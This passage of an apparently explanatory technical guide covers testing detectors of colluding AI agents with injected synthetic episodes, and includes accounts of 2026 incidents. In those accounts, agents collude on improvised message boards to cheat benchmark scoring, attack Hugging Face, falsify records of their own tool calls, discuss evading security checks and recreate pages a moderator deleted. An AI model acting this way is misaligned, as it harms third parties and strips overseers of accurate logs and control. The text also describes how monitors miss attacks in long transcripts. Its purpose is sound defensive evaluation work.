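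Aviv and Haeberlen say the only reliable way to avoid such mismatches would be to release the botnet on the real network, which would be unethical. Operators of AI agents can instead run the live tests with fake credentials described earlier, which are less drastic but have their own risks.

### The group's shape

Evaluators who invent a conspiracy may give it more internal contact than a real one would have. Research on finding abnormal nodes in graphs shows how easily a detector can exploit this. A graph is a set of linked nodes, such as agents linked by the messages they exchange.

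*Unsupervised Graph Outlier Detection* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) examines the standard way to inject abnormal groups, which is to pick 15 nodes at random and link each one to all the others. In the paper's three citation networks, a typical node has one to three links, but each injected node has at least 14. A detector can therefore find the injected nodes by counting links, without checking whether the linked nodes are related.

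The standard way to inject nodes with abnormal content has a less obvious flaw. A list of numbers, or vector, describes each node. To make a node abnormal, researchers draw 50 other nodes at random and copy the vector that lies farthest from the original. The squared distance between a candidate s and the original t is

|s − t|² = |s|² − 2|s||t| cos α + |t|²

where |s| and |t| are the lengths of the vectors and α is the angle between them. Once |s| is larger than |t| cos α, a longer candidate is always farther away, so the farthest of 50 candidates is usually a long one. Vector length alone then picks out the injected nodes with an AUC of nearly 0.98. An evaluator who generated 50 versions of an agent episode and kept the one least like normal work could make the same mistake, for example by always keeping one of the longest.

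Huang and colleagues combined the two giveaways, number of links and vector length, into one score, which reached an AUC between 0.75 and 0.94 on four datasets. It beat all five published deep-learning detectors on two datasets and came close to the best of them on the other two. The test therefore could not show whether the detectors were good at finding abnormal nodes.

The researchers also injected abnormal nodes without changing the number of links, by replacing a node's real neighbours with random nodes from other communities. On the Cora citation network, the score of one detector, CoLA, fell from 0.94 on the fully linked groups to 0.66 on the rewired nodes, while that of another, Dominant, rose from 0.70 to 0.84. The two tests also differed in other ways, such as the share of abnormal nodes, but the reversed ranking is a reason not to choose between detectors using only one injection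 method.

Whether an injected case's shape gives it away depends on the background data. On Flickr, a social network where the average node has about 32 links, a node with 15 extra links is not unusual, and counting links helped much less. Similarly, four agents that all message one another would stand out in a project where agents normally report to one coordinator, but not in a project where all agents message one another.

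*BOND* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2022) compared 14 detectors on synthetic and organic (naturally occurring) abnormal nodes. One detector, DONE, had an average AUC of 0.82 to 0.85 on three datasets with injected nodes, but 0.85, 0.54, 0.47, 0.43 and 0.42 on five datasets with organic ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that many deep-learning methods for graphs do well on synthetic cases but are "useless" on organic ones.

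Artifacts may not be the main reason for this gap. The synthetic and organic cases came from different datasets, and some of the organic sets are tiny (one has only five abnormal nodes). DONE did well on only one organic dataset, from the social network Weibo. Its abnormal nodes were unusually well connected and differed from their neighbours, much like the injected kinds. In two of the other datasets, abnormal nodes had neither property. Performance on synthetic cases therefore seems to predict performance on organic cases of the same type, but not on other types.

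### The outcome

The outcome of an attack is a real trace, because a successful organic episode would leave it too. But a test is misleading if the detector only has to recognise that outcome. In the committee simulations, votes define success, so any data from after the vote include the outcome. Mohsin and Rahman tested a rule that flags an episode if anyone voted for the target. Its AUROC was 0.990 after the vote, but it found nothing before the vote.

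Language models acting as judges had a similar problem. Two models each scored 0.97 when they read the conversation after the vote and 0.67 when they read it before. This result is directly relevant to logs because the judges saw only text.

A high AUROC is not enough to detect this problem or rule it out. In the code review task, honest boards sometimes approve a flawed change, so a vote for approval is weaker evidence of collusion. The vote rule still had an AUROC of 0.98, but it caught only 15% of attempts when false alarms were limited to 1%.

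In the credential theft, agent D's transfer to an outside address is the equivalent of the vote. If evaluators inject only completed thefts and score them after the transfer, a detector that looks for suspicious transfers can catch every one without detecting A, B or C. Estimated recall would then be a poor guide to how well the detector catches attempts that stop earlier or connects the four agents. If all the transfers also go to one test address, the detector can catch the thefts by matching that address alone.

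### When injected episodes are harder to catch

Injection can also make recall look too low, because evaluators often tell the agents to hide what they are doing, while agents that start colluding unprompted may not hide it. Mohsin and Rahman tested their best probe on episodes from Shi and colleagues (2026), in which agents colluded without being told to and discussed it openly.

| Detector | AUROC on instructed, hidden collusion | AUROC on unprompted, open collusion |
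|---|---|---|
| Best probe | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Simple word-based classifier | 0.68 | 0.89 |

An operator who chose between the two detectors based on the instructed episodes would have picked the probe, which was no better than guessing on the unprompted ones. The comparison is not entirely fair to the probe, since the researchers did not retrain it for the new episodes. It still suggests that testing on injected episodes can make a text-based detector look worse than it is, because agents told to be discreet leave out the messages that the detector could have caught.

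More specific instructions make detection harder still. When Mohsin and Rahman warned all agents that a monitor was reading their messages and internal states, recall fell from 87% to 71%. When they also told the colluders to evade the monitor, recall fell to 55%. Most of the loss came from a general drop in scores, and resetting the threshold recovered much of it. The red team in ADAMS similarly scripted its three thieves to communicate as little as possible. Such episodes help estimate recall against a careful adversary, but they may be subtler than anything ordinary agents would do on their own.

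Injected episodes can also lack the consequences of a real attack. Aviv and Haeberlen note that researchers may remove the harmful parts of a botnet before they record it, which protects other people but makes the recording less realistic. In the injected credential theft, the fake credentials do not give access to anything. A real theft might lead to logins from an unknown address, a locked account and a bystander agent asking why its password no longer works. A detector that relies on these consequences will miss an injected theft that has none of them.

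The background traffic can also interfere. Aviv and Haeberlen describe a test of TĀMD, a botnet detector that looks for groups of computers contacting the same suspicious destinations. Researchers overlaid a large botnet on real traffic, and the detector caught fewer of its members than expected. Some of the computers chosen as hosts were already visiting a different suspicious site, so the detector put them in a separate group. Nobody could identify that site because the background data were anonymous. For agents, the equivalent would be adding a theft to the sessions of agents that were already doing something unusual together.

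Errors in opposite directions can partly cancel out. Suppose that, out of 100 injected episodes, an artifact lets the detector catch 15 it would otherwise miss, and missing consequences make it miss 10 it would otherwise catch. Estimated recall is then only 5 points too high, although the detector's result is wrong for 25 episodes. The next change to the detector could remove one error and leave the other. Evaluators therefore can't assume that recall on injected episodes is an upper or lower limit without testing for both kinds of error.

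### The length of the surrounding log

The harmless activity around an attack affects recall even when the attack carries no artifact. In 2026 tests, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 acted as monitors and checked transcripts in which an AI agent had disabled a firewall. They missed the attack 2 to 30 times as often when 800,000 tokens of harmless activity were added before it.

Even obvious attacks were harder to detect in long transcripts, where none of the three models caught all of them. For each attack, the testers added a single command to a real coding session that either sent the user's data to an outside address or downloaded and ran a script. Detection was worst when the attack was in the middle of the transcript. In the firewall test, with 500,000 tokens before the attack and 100,000 after it, one model's detection rate dropped to 5% when it answered without extended reasoning.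 The drop was much smaller with reasoning. Newer models may also do better.

Earlier benchmarks for monitoring agents rarely used transcripts of more than 100,000 tokens, although those of real coding agents often exceed 500,000. Evaluators have reason to inject episodes into short sessions, which are cheaper to run and easier to keep consistent. But a detector might catch 95% of attacks in short sessions and only 60% in long ones. If 90% of the injected episodes go into short sessions, estimated recall will be about 92%. If 70% of the operator's real sessions are long and attacks are equally likely in short and long sessions, true recall is about 71%.

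The effect could be larger for coordinated episodes. If a monitor reads four agents' transcripts of 300,000 tokens each, it has to find an attack whose steps are scattered across all four, a total of 1.2 million tokens. The 2026 tests covered only attacks confined to a short stretch of one transcript, so they don't measure the effect in this case.

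## Testing whether the detector reacts to the injection itself

In the running example, the classifier flags 80 of 100 injected episodes, but it may have caught some of them because of artifacts of the injection. Five tests help evaluators find out how many. Two of them need harmless injected episodes, which contain legitimate group work and are made and inserted the same way as the attacks.

The harmless version of the credential theft could be an inventory that the security team asked for. Agent A lists the files, B reads the configuration file, C summarises which credentials are about to expire, and D sends the summary to the security team. The same evaluators write the script, run the agents in the same sandbox and insert the logs with the same software, so most artifacts in the theft should also appear in the inventory.

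Evaluators should run the tests in the order listed here, starting with the one that requires the fewest resources. The fifth test needs templates that the detector's developers have never seen, so evaluators have to set some aside at the start.

### Test 1: Score surface features only

Evaluators describe each group with a few numbers that don't capture what the agents did, such as group size, duration, message length, the gap between steps and the share of failed tool calls. They fit a simple model to some of the injected attacks and some native group work (real, harmless activity already in the logs), then score the rest. If this model, set to the detector's false-alarm rate, catches most of the attacks that the detector catches, the detector may be reacting to the injection itself.

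The evidence comes from research on prompt injection, the hidden-instruction attack described earlier, which is unrelated to injecting test episodes. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) tested probes on six models working in simulated banking, office, chat and travel applications. A classifier using only seven numbers, four for the position in the conversation and three for text length, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, close to the probes' scores. Using position alone, the AUROC was 0.80 to 0.86.

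They then compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment of the same task without the attacker's text, and the seven numbers fell to between 0.65 and 0.75. Evaluators of agent groups should likewise choose native groups from the same projects and weeks as the injected ones, because otherwise a high score might reflect only where they chose to inject.

Even a simple model can overfit when there are few episodes, so a nearly fixed formula is safer. *Three Revisits to Node-Level Graph Anomaly Detection* (2024) uses a formula with a single adjustable weight to combine the two giveaways of injected graph nodes described earlier, vector length and number of links.

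The features must also be available to the detector. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, found that four numbers could perfectly identify attacks in a web page's text. One was the difference in prompt length between each step and its clean version. That difference is zero for every clean step by construction, and an operator's log doesn't contain it.

A high surface score does not prove that there is an artifact, since real thieves may also need more messages than usual. A low score is also weak evidence that there isn't one. In that study, the four numbers reached only 0.614 on attacks shown as on-screen banners, while the probe reached 0.998. But the probe gave gibberish banners almost the same scores as malicious ones.

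### Test 2: Train a classifier to spot harmless injections

If injection leaves no trace, nobody should be able to tell harmless injected episodes from similar native group work. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes a general way to check whether two sets of examples differ. The method has five steps when applied to agent groups.

1. Label the harmless injected episodes 1 and an equal number of native groups 0.
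2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a new classifier, separate from the detector, to predict the labels.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Compare that accuracy with guessing.

If the two sets do not differ, the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution with probability 1/2. With n test groups, accuracy has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1/(2√n). With 100 test groups, 59 or more correct answers would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so a score that high is a bad result because it suggests that the sets differ.

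Passing the test means little if the sample is small. If the classifier's true accuracy is 0.5 + ε, the chance of detecting the difference is approximately

power = Φ((ε√n − z/2) / √(1/4 − ε²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is 1.645 for a 5% significance level.

| True accuracy | 50 test groups | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 17% | 26% | 41% | 64% |
| 60% | 41% | 64% | 89% | 99% |
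| 70% | 90% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

An artifact that appears in a share a of the injected episodes, and in no native group, allows an accuracy of 0.5 + a/2 in telling the two apart. If 10% of the episodes carry it, the best possible accuracy is 55%, and a test with 100 groups would probably miss the artifact, even though it could add up to 10 percentage points to estimated recall.

When episodes share templates, the shuffling step should keep all variants of a template on the same side of the split. Otherwise, the classifier can succeed by memorizing a file name that appears in both sets. Results within a template are still correlated, so the binomial formula understates their uncertainty. Li and colleagues had a similar problem with steps from the same browsing session, so they calculated their margins of error by resampling whole sessions.

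When the test finds a difference, evaluators can look for its source in the classifier's most important features and in the groups the classifier labelled most confidently. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) describes an alternative test that uses the classifier's estimated probabilities instead of counting its right and wrong answers, and approximates a likelihood ratio test.

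The detector may not use the difference that the new classifier found. Lopez-Paz and Oquab trained a classifier to tell real photographs from computer-generated ones, and it was nearly perfect however good the pictures looked, because the generators left a faint checkerboard pattern in the pixels. They then converted every image into the features of a network trained on natural photographs, and the test became useful for ranking the generators. Evaluators can run the test twice, once on the raw log entries and once on only the fields that the detector reads. A trace found only in the raw entries does not affect the current recall estimate, though a reviewer might notice it or the next version of the detector might use it.

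### Test 3: Run the detector on harmless injected episodes

Evaluators run the real detector on harmless injected episodes with its usual threshold and the same catch rule as for the attacks, so an alarm counts only if it names at least two of the injected agents. If the detector flags 30 of 100 of these episodes but almost no native group work, something about how the evaluators made or inserted the episodes is setting it off.

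The native groups have to do the same kind of work as the injected ones. A detector might flag 30% of credential inventories because inventories look like theft, whoever made them. It would then flag 30% of the native inventories too, and those flags would be a false-alarm problem rather than evidence that the detector reacts to injection artifacts.

Kale and Vishwanath ran a version of this test with harmless notices formatted like the attacks. At the default threshold, probes trained in the standard way flagged a median of 98% of the notices and 80% of the clean twins. At a stricter threshold that only 1% of normal tool outputs would cross, the probes flagged 22% of the notices. Evaluators who don't test at the operator's threshold could therefore find a large problem that hardly matters in practice, or miss one that does matter.

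A poorly matched harmless control can make a detector look better than it is. Li and colleagues' planned control used a harmless banner that differed from the malicious one in colour, length and tone. The probe barely separated pages with these harmless banners from clean pages (AUC 0.537), so it seemed to ignore them. When the harmless banner matched the malicious one in colour, font, position and approximate length, the AUC rose to 0.993.

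A small test cannot prove that two kinds of case are equivalent. In the same study, the probe scored 0.489, about the same as guessing, in a direct comparison between malicious and gibberish banners. But with only 20 pairs, the 95% interval ran from 0.327 to 0.647, so a moderate difference was still possible.

Evaluators should compare scores as well as alarms. Suppose the threshold is 3, an injection artifact adds 1.5 to a group's score, and evidence of an attack adds 2. A harmless injected episode scores 1.5 and raises no alarm, while an injected attack scores 3.5 and raises one, though it would have scored only 2 without the artifact. Harmless injections would then cause no false alarms even if every detected attack depended on the artifact.

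### Test 4: Remove one trace at a time

If an earlier test gives a bad result, evaluators list the suspected traces of the injection, change one of them in every attack, and score the same episodes again. Garcia Cordero and colleagues categorize defects in network datasets, and four of their categories suggest what to look for in agent logs.

| Defect | Example from network data | Possible equivalent in agent logs |
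|---|---|---|
| Impossible data | Packets larger than the hardware supports | A tool call longer than the system accepts |
| Outdated data | A field filled in according to an old standard | A tool name that the operator has since replaced |
| Predictable patterns | The same delay between all replies in a simulated scan | Agents that always answer after two seconds |
| Unrealistic cleanness | No damaged or repeated packets | No failed or repeated tool calls |

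Deleting a field can leave a new trace, so it is better to replace suspicious values with values drawn at random from native entries. As a check, evaluators can make the same kind of edit to some native groups. If those groups' scores change too, the detector is reacting to the edit.

A large drop in recall after removing a trace is a bad result, but a small drop doesn't show that the detector ignores the trace. Suppose recall falls from 80% to 79% when evaluators only vary the outside address, to 78% when they only correct the timing, and to 64% when they do both. The detector could detect most of the affected episodes from either trace alone. Evaluators should therefore also remove all the suspected traces together and then put them back one by one.

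Kale and Vishwanath's results show how misleading a single removal can be. The standard probes flagged 98% of the harmless notices that used the attacks' formatting. They also flagged a median of 98% of the attacks after that formatting was stripped, which on its own would suggest that formatting did not matter.

Evaluators can remove only the traces they have thought of, and some, such as an instruction to collude, are hard to remove cleanly. A better check for that trace is to include agents that receive the instruction and refuse it, as Mohsin and Rahman did.

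### Test 5: Use templates the developers haven't seen

Developers who have seen the injected episodes may unintentionally tune the detector to them. Evaluators can measure this by withholding some episode templates from developers and comparing recall on those with recall on the templates developers have seen. They should choose the withheld templates at random, because recall would also be lower on the withheld set if its episodes were harder to detect for other reasons.

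Suppose the developers have seen 12 of 20 templates, with five variants of each. The detector catches 54 of the 60 episodes from those templates (90%) and 26 of the other 40 (65%). Overall recall is still 80%, but the 65% is the fairer estimate for attacks the developers didn't anticipate. With a within-template correlation of 0.5, the margin of error on the 25-point gap is about 29 points, so 20 templates are too few to be sure the gap is real.

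The harmless cases need new templates as well. After Kale and Vishwanath retrained their classifier with harmless notices in one format, it flagged 11% of new notices in that format and 49% of those in two other formats. They also point out that their simulated attacks reuse the same bank account or email address throughout an application, so the classifier may detect some attacks by recognising that account or address.

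New wordings can also shift the threshold. Mohsin and Rahman solved this by setting the threshold on a wording that the probe had not seen in training, which gave a false-alarm rate of 1.0% against a target of 1%. When they moved a probe and its threshold to a different task, the rate rose to between 2.5% and 4%, so a threshold may need resetting for each kind of work.

Unseen templates usually come from the same people and sandbox as the seen ones. If every template has the same odd date format, recall will be equally inflated on both sets, and this test will show no gap.

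### Correcting the recall estimate

The results of test 3 allow a rough correction. The detector flags 80% of injected attacks and 30% of harmless injected episodes, but almost no native group work. Suppose that an artifact triggers an alarm in 30% of all injected episodes, and that evidence of the attack triggers one independently, with a probability R that the evaluators want to know. The detector misses an attack only if neither triggers an alarm, so

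1 − 0.80 = (1 − 0.30) × (1 − R)

R = (0.80 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.71

Without independence, R can be anywhere from 0.50, if the detector would have caught none of the artifact-triggered episodes from the attack itself, to 0.80, if it would have caught all of them. Noisy episodes might contain more evidence and more of the generator's style, which would put R above 0.71. But if the quietest attacks needed the most editing to fit into the logs, they would carry more artifacts and R would be below 0.71.

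The next table shows two cases with the same totals but very different results. In both, half the episodes come from scripts and half from live agents, the overall rates are 80% and 30%, and the independence formula holds within each half.

| | Attacks flagged | Harmless injected episodes flagged | Corrected recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, scripted | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Case 1, live | 60% | 0% | 60% |
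| Case 2, scripted | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Case 2, live | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The formula gives 71% for the combined figures in both cases, but average recall is 80% in case 1 and 50% in case 2. Evaluators who make episodes in several ways should therefore correct each batch separately and then average the results.

Random error also makes the estimate less precise. With 100 independent episodes of each kind, the 95% interval for R is about 0.57 to 0.81, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for the uncorrected figure. Most of the uncertainty comes from the attacks, so evaluators don't need as many harmless episodes. Using only 50 would barely widen the interval.

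The correction also assumes that both kinds of injected episode carry the same artifacts. For example, agents in an attack may be told to hide from a monitor, which can change how they write, while agents doing a harmless inventory don't need that instruction. If the attacks carry extra artifacts, the 30% is too low and the corrected recall is too high.

The formula and the lower limit of 0.50 assume that an artifact or the attack evidence can each trigger an alarm alone, so they fail for detectors that add up weak signals, as in the example under test 3, where R could be zero. Correcting the scores works better for such a detector. If harmless injected episodes score 0.8 higher on average than matched native groups, evaluators can subtract 0.8 from each attack's score and recount the flagged attacks. If 14 of the 80 flagged attacks had scored between 3 and 3.8, recall would fall to 66%.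 This correction assumes that the artifact raises every score by about the same amount.

### What harmless episodes can't test

Tests 2 and 3 compare harmless episodes with other harmless episodes, so they don't check whether the malicious part of an injected attack resembles that of an organic one. Suppose the scripted thieves always call their target "the secret", and the detector has learned to look for that word. The harmless inventory has no secret, so both tests pass. The detector then catches 80% of the injected thefts but might catch far fewer organic ones, because the agents involved would have no reason to use the word.

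Removing traces helps only if someone suspects the word, and using new templates helps only if someone writes one without it. To check the malicious part directly, evaluators need real attacks to compare it with.

### Why fooling one classifier isn't enough

If the episodes fail the two-sample test, repeatedly repairing them and retraining the classifier until its accuracy drops to 50% may make the classifier a poor test. Generative adversarial networks use a similar process, in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, can't tell from real ones. Lopez-Paz and Oquab warn that the discriminator may overfit to particular artifacts of its generator and become a poor test, so they train a fresh one on data that neither network has used.

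Repeating the test until it passes also makes a lucky result likely. If the true accuracy is 60%, a test with 100 groups detects the difference 64% of the time. If the evaluator's repairs achieve nothing, three tries with new test groups still give about a 74% chance of at least one pass.

Repeated repairs can also make the episodes match the background too closely, for example by cutting messages that the agents need to coordinate. A sounder approach is to hold out a batch of episodes from templates that played no part in the repairs, and test it once with a new classifier of a different type. A pass would still only show that this classifier, with this much data, found no difference in the harmless material.

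### Repair, correct or report a range

If the detector gives harmless injected episodes the same scores as matched native groups, and recall holds up on unseen templates, the operator can report the uncorrected recall estimate. Otherwise, what to report depends on what the evaluators know about the artifact.

1. **Repair** the episodes if test 4 identifies a trace that raises recall and evaluators can replace it without changing what the agents do. They then make new episodes and repeat tests 2 and 3. If the operator trains its own detector, it can repair that too, by adding harmless injected episodes to the training data. In Kale and Vishwanath's experiments, adding matched harmless examples and some unformatted attacks cut alarms on harmless notices from 95% to 11% with the same type of classifier. In applications that were new to the classifier, however, it also cut detection of unformatted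 attacks from 89% to 58% at the default threshold.
2. **Correct** the estimate if evaluators can't find or remove the trace, but have good reason to think that it acts independently of the attack evidence and is equally common in both kinds of episode. In the example, they would report 71%, along with the uncorrected 80% and the assumptions.
3. **Report only a range** if they can't defend independence. Here that is 50% to 80%, before random error. An operator that needs recall of at least 40% can still use this result, while one that needs 60% can't. If the detector flagged 70% of harmless injected episodes, the range would be 10% to 80%, and the evaluators should discard the batch and build a new one. They should do the same if they can't defend the assumption that both kinds of episode carry the same artifacts, because the range depends on it as well.

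## Comparing injected episodes with recorded incidents

The two best-documented organic episodes come from 2026. In both, AI agents with separate tasks found a shared space online and turned it into a message board. Evaluators can compare their synthetic episodes with these incidents and run the recorded logs through the detector.

### The Hugging Face incident

In early July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them began leaving each other messages in an internal software service, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. METR investigated with the chief scientist of Redwood Research and counted more than 70,000 messages and files between the evening of July 8 and the end of July 13.

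Nobody had told the agents to form a group. Many had a task with no solution and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored their work. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that no model had solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents spent more than two days on other ways to cheat before they turned to Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scoring worked.

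The group grew quickly as more agents found the board. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. During the attack, 533 agents were active on the board, and over 90% of them soon joined in. METR describes one agent that called the activity malicious and stayed out, and a few others that limited what they did. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none tried to.

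Some agents also falsified the record of their own tool calls. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (7%), always as small tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because the false entries were in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. The monitors may read a different copy of the log, but neither organisation explains the difference.

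OpenAI has monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but they mainly covered internal coding agents and were not running on these evaluations. Ordinary security tools did raise alarms, and on June 27 one of them detected a port sweep (a search for open network connections). Staff traced it to an earlier ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Whether that alert counts as a catch therefore depends on which stage the rule for a catch uses, such as raising an alert or stopping the run. OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

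### What the investigators could not check

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems, and they had no access to the research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI could redact non-public information from METR's report. The review covered only June 26 to July 13 and excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, so METR did not test OpenAI's claims about its monitors.

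The data also had gaps. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the main board. To check how complete the set was, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. It estimates that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of agent activity on the board. Most transcripts lack a small part of the agent's work, and none has times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct those times.

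There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. They warn that its analysis was often unreliable. Their counts are accurate enough to show that the group was far larger than a typical injected one, but not to tell whether 1% or 3% of the agents refused.

### The wiki incident

On September 4, 2026, the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, reported that agents had used a German programming wiki called DSEwiki as a message board. The agents seem to have been working on a web research benchmark (Willison, *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, 2026). In six weeks, they posted about 18,000 messages under 3,700 self-chosen names and shared test answers, among other things (Ars Technica, *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their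 sandbox on public wiki*, 2026). The agents called themselves OpenAI models. About 98.5% of nearly 17,000 agent edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI often uses (ICT Business, *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*).

*Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) statistically analyses data that the Nightingale researchers released. The data contains 14,591 revisions (saved versions of a page) and 3,103 labelled identities. An identity is a name attached to edits, so the number of separate agents is uncertain. The analysis is a single-author preprint, and it labels the agents' behaviour using rules of thumb, such as word searches, that Murtuza checked only on a sample.

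### Thirty-three matches or 4,320

To count the revisions in which agents were communicating with each other, Murtuza first searched for ordinary words such as "message", "send", "reply" and "contact". The search matched only 33 revisions. It still matched 33 after a correction added 3,175 revisions, including the wiki's front page, where the Nightingale researchers had found much of the communication they quote.

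Murtuza concluded that the word list was the problem and read a sample of the raw text. The agents wrote about relays, cohorts and timers, numbered their question rounds R1 to R5, and signed off with dashes and a name. One post reads "R3 confirmed, urgent status request for next cohort." The word "relay" alone appears in 2,868 revisions. A new search combining the agents' terms with the ordinary words matched 4,320 of 13,692 revisions, or 31.6%. The ordinary words alone had found less than 1% of these.

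Injected episodes could easily have hidden this failure. Suppose evaluators had written the agents' messages for 100 injected episodes themselves and tested the ordinary-word search on them. The messages would probably have used words like "sent", "replied" and "contacted". The search might have caught 95 of the 100 episodes, because the evaluators and the designer of the search had the same wrong idea of how agents talk to each other.

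Under a lenient catch rule, even 33 matches would have been enough to catch the wiki episode because it was so large. A small group would have been much more likely to escape detection. If four agents exchange 30 messages and each message has the same 0.8% chance of containing an ordinary communication word, the chance of at least one match is about 21%.

Adding "relay" and "cohort" to every word list would not solve the problem. Many of the messages METR quotes from the Hugging Face incident contain the word "reply", so the ordinary-word search might have worked much better there. The two groups of agents wrote differently even though they apparently came from the same company and were active within a few months of each other. Evaluators can reduce the risk by having live agents write their own messages, without examples to copy, and by using several models and kinds of task. A language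 model that judges meaning should depend less on particular words, but it also needs testing on shorthand, because messages on the Hugging Face board often ran abbreviations and task numbers together in capitals.

The figure of 4,320 is uncertain. Murtuza checked 132 of the matching revisions and found that each contained at least one of the more reliable terms. This shows that the search worked as designed, but it is weaker evidence that every match was a message to another agent. Murtuza did not check the 9,372 revisions that did not match, so the recall of the new search is unknown. The gap between 4,320 and 33 is still too large for these uncertainties to eliminate.

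### Agents that edited the same pages

A group-level classifier could use timing instead of words. Murtuza took every pair of revisions made to the same page within 24 hours and counted how many came from different agents. He then shuffled the agents' names among the revisions 2,000 times to see what the count would be by chance. If agents had worked on pages together, the real count should have been higher than the shuffled ones.

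Among agents with at least five edits, 24,052 of 27,162 pairs (89%) came from different agents, fewer than chance would give (p ≈ 0.001). The statistic therefore showed same-agent clustering rather than cross-agent coordination. Murtuza attributes this to single agents often building up long pages of links over several edits in a row. The agents were also passing messages to each other, but the statistic did not detect this. Murtuza adds that the test has limited power to detect moderate coordination because it divides the edits among 606 agents.

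An earlier version of the test mistakenly found strong evidence of coordination (p ≈ 0.0005) because it kept only the pairs from different agents before shuffling. All 2,286,667 pairs therefore counted as cross-agent. Evaluators could make a similar error if they used the answer key to choose which groups the detector scores.

If evaluators script agents A to D to take turns in every shared file, a detector that looks for alternating edits will find them easily. The corrected result shows less alternation on the wiki than expected by chance, so injected episodes should include long stretches in which one agent works alone.

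### How the incidents differ from injected episodes

The table compares both incidents with the credential theft by agents A to D, which is typical of what evaluators can build by hand.

| | Injected credential theft | Hugging Face incident | Wiki incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 4 agents | About 1,200 on the board, 700 in the attack | 3,103 labelled identities |
| Duration | Just over two days | Five days in the investigation, with earlier boards since May | About six weeks |
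| How agents joined | The script assigned roles | They found the board during their tasks | They found the wiki during their tasks |
| Openness of messages | Few and discreet | Over 70,000 messages and files, many openly about cheating | About 18,000 posts on a public site |
| Refusers | As many as the evaluators add | Few | Unknown |
| Log integrity | Complete and accurate | False entries in 7% of transcripts and small gaps in most | Many deletions not linked to a revision |
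| Side effects | Usually none | Stolen data, and OpenAI systems that needed rebuilding | Vandalised pages and weeks of work for a moderator |

The number of refusers on the wiki is unknown because an agent that read the messages and decided not to take part would have left no edit. In the Hugging Face data, investigators could look for refusers because they had the agents' reasoning.

Evaluators don't need to inject groups as large as those in these incidents. Both incidents apparently involved one company's models, and the Hugging Face agents had a strong reason to cheat because so many of their tasks had no solution. An operator with 50 agents doing office work will never see a group of 700. But the catch rule should still work if a group is larger than expected. If an alarm correctly flags 20 of 700 attackers, the Jaccard overlap is only 0.03, so a rule that requires 0.5 would count a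 useful alarm as a miss. A rule that requires two true members would count it as a catch, even though 680 attackers remain unidentified. For large groups, evaluators should also report the share of members that the alarm flags.

How openly the agents act probably affects recall more. METR found that the agents often reasoned about evading automated security checks but only rarely about hiding from people. Telling injected agents to be discreet can make a text-based detector look worse than it is, so evaluators should inject both open and secretive groups and report recall for each.

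Evaluators can easily overlook false log entries because injected logs are normally accurate. In a few injected episodes, they could change one recorded tool output so that it disagrees with an independent log, such as the network gateway's. To notice the conflict, a detector would have to compare the two logs rather than read only the agents' transcripts. Evaluators could also delete small parts of some sessions if the operator's real logs have such gaps.

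People outside the group react too. Murtuza found 62 revisions, made under 53 different identities, in which agents recreated a page that the wiki's moderator had deleted. More often the agents moved on, and on average a page was edited less in the week after a deletion. Few injected episodes include anyone who interferes with the agents. Evaluators who use live agents could delete one of the group's files halfway through the episode and record what the agents do next.

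### Replaying an incident through the detector

Evaluators can also replay the incident's own logs. After they adapt the names and dates, as described earlier for old logs, the replay has five steps.

1. Fix the version of the detector, and note whether its developers knew about the incident.
2. Add bystanders. METR's transcripts come almost entirely from agents that used the board, so a detector that flagged everyone would look perfect. Evaluators also need logs from agents in the same runs that never found it.
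3. Check that the conversion has not lost anything. In Murtuza's data, two files wrote page names differently, so none of the 5,217 deletions matched a page at first. After a correction, 3,969 did. In a replay, an error like this would look like a miss by the detector.
4. Feed in the entries in order of time, so that the detector never sees later events. If the times are reconstructed, shift them slightly at random and repeat the replay to see whether the result changes.
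5. Record the first alarm that meets the catch rule. Later alarms matter less, because the operator might have stopped the agents by then.

Finding suitable bystanders is harder for the wiki. ICT Business reports that the site had seen only about 20 edits in the previous decade, so almost any detector of unusual activity would have flagged the agents' edits. Evaluators could insert those edits into the history of a busier site, but that could add artifacts.

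OpenAI did something close to a replay when it ran its auto-review system on some transcripts from the incident. In this system, a second model checks risky tool calls before an agent carries them out. In preliminary experiments, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. OpenAI does not say how many transcripts it tested or how often the system flags harmless work. The system also judges one agent's actions at a time rather than a group's.

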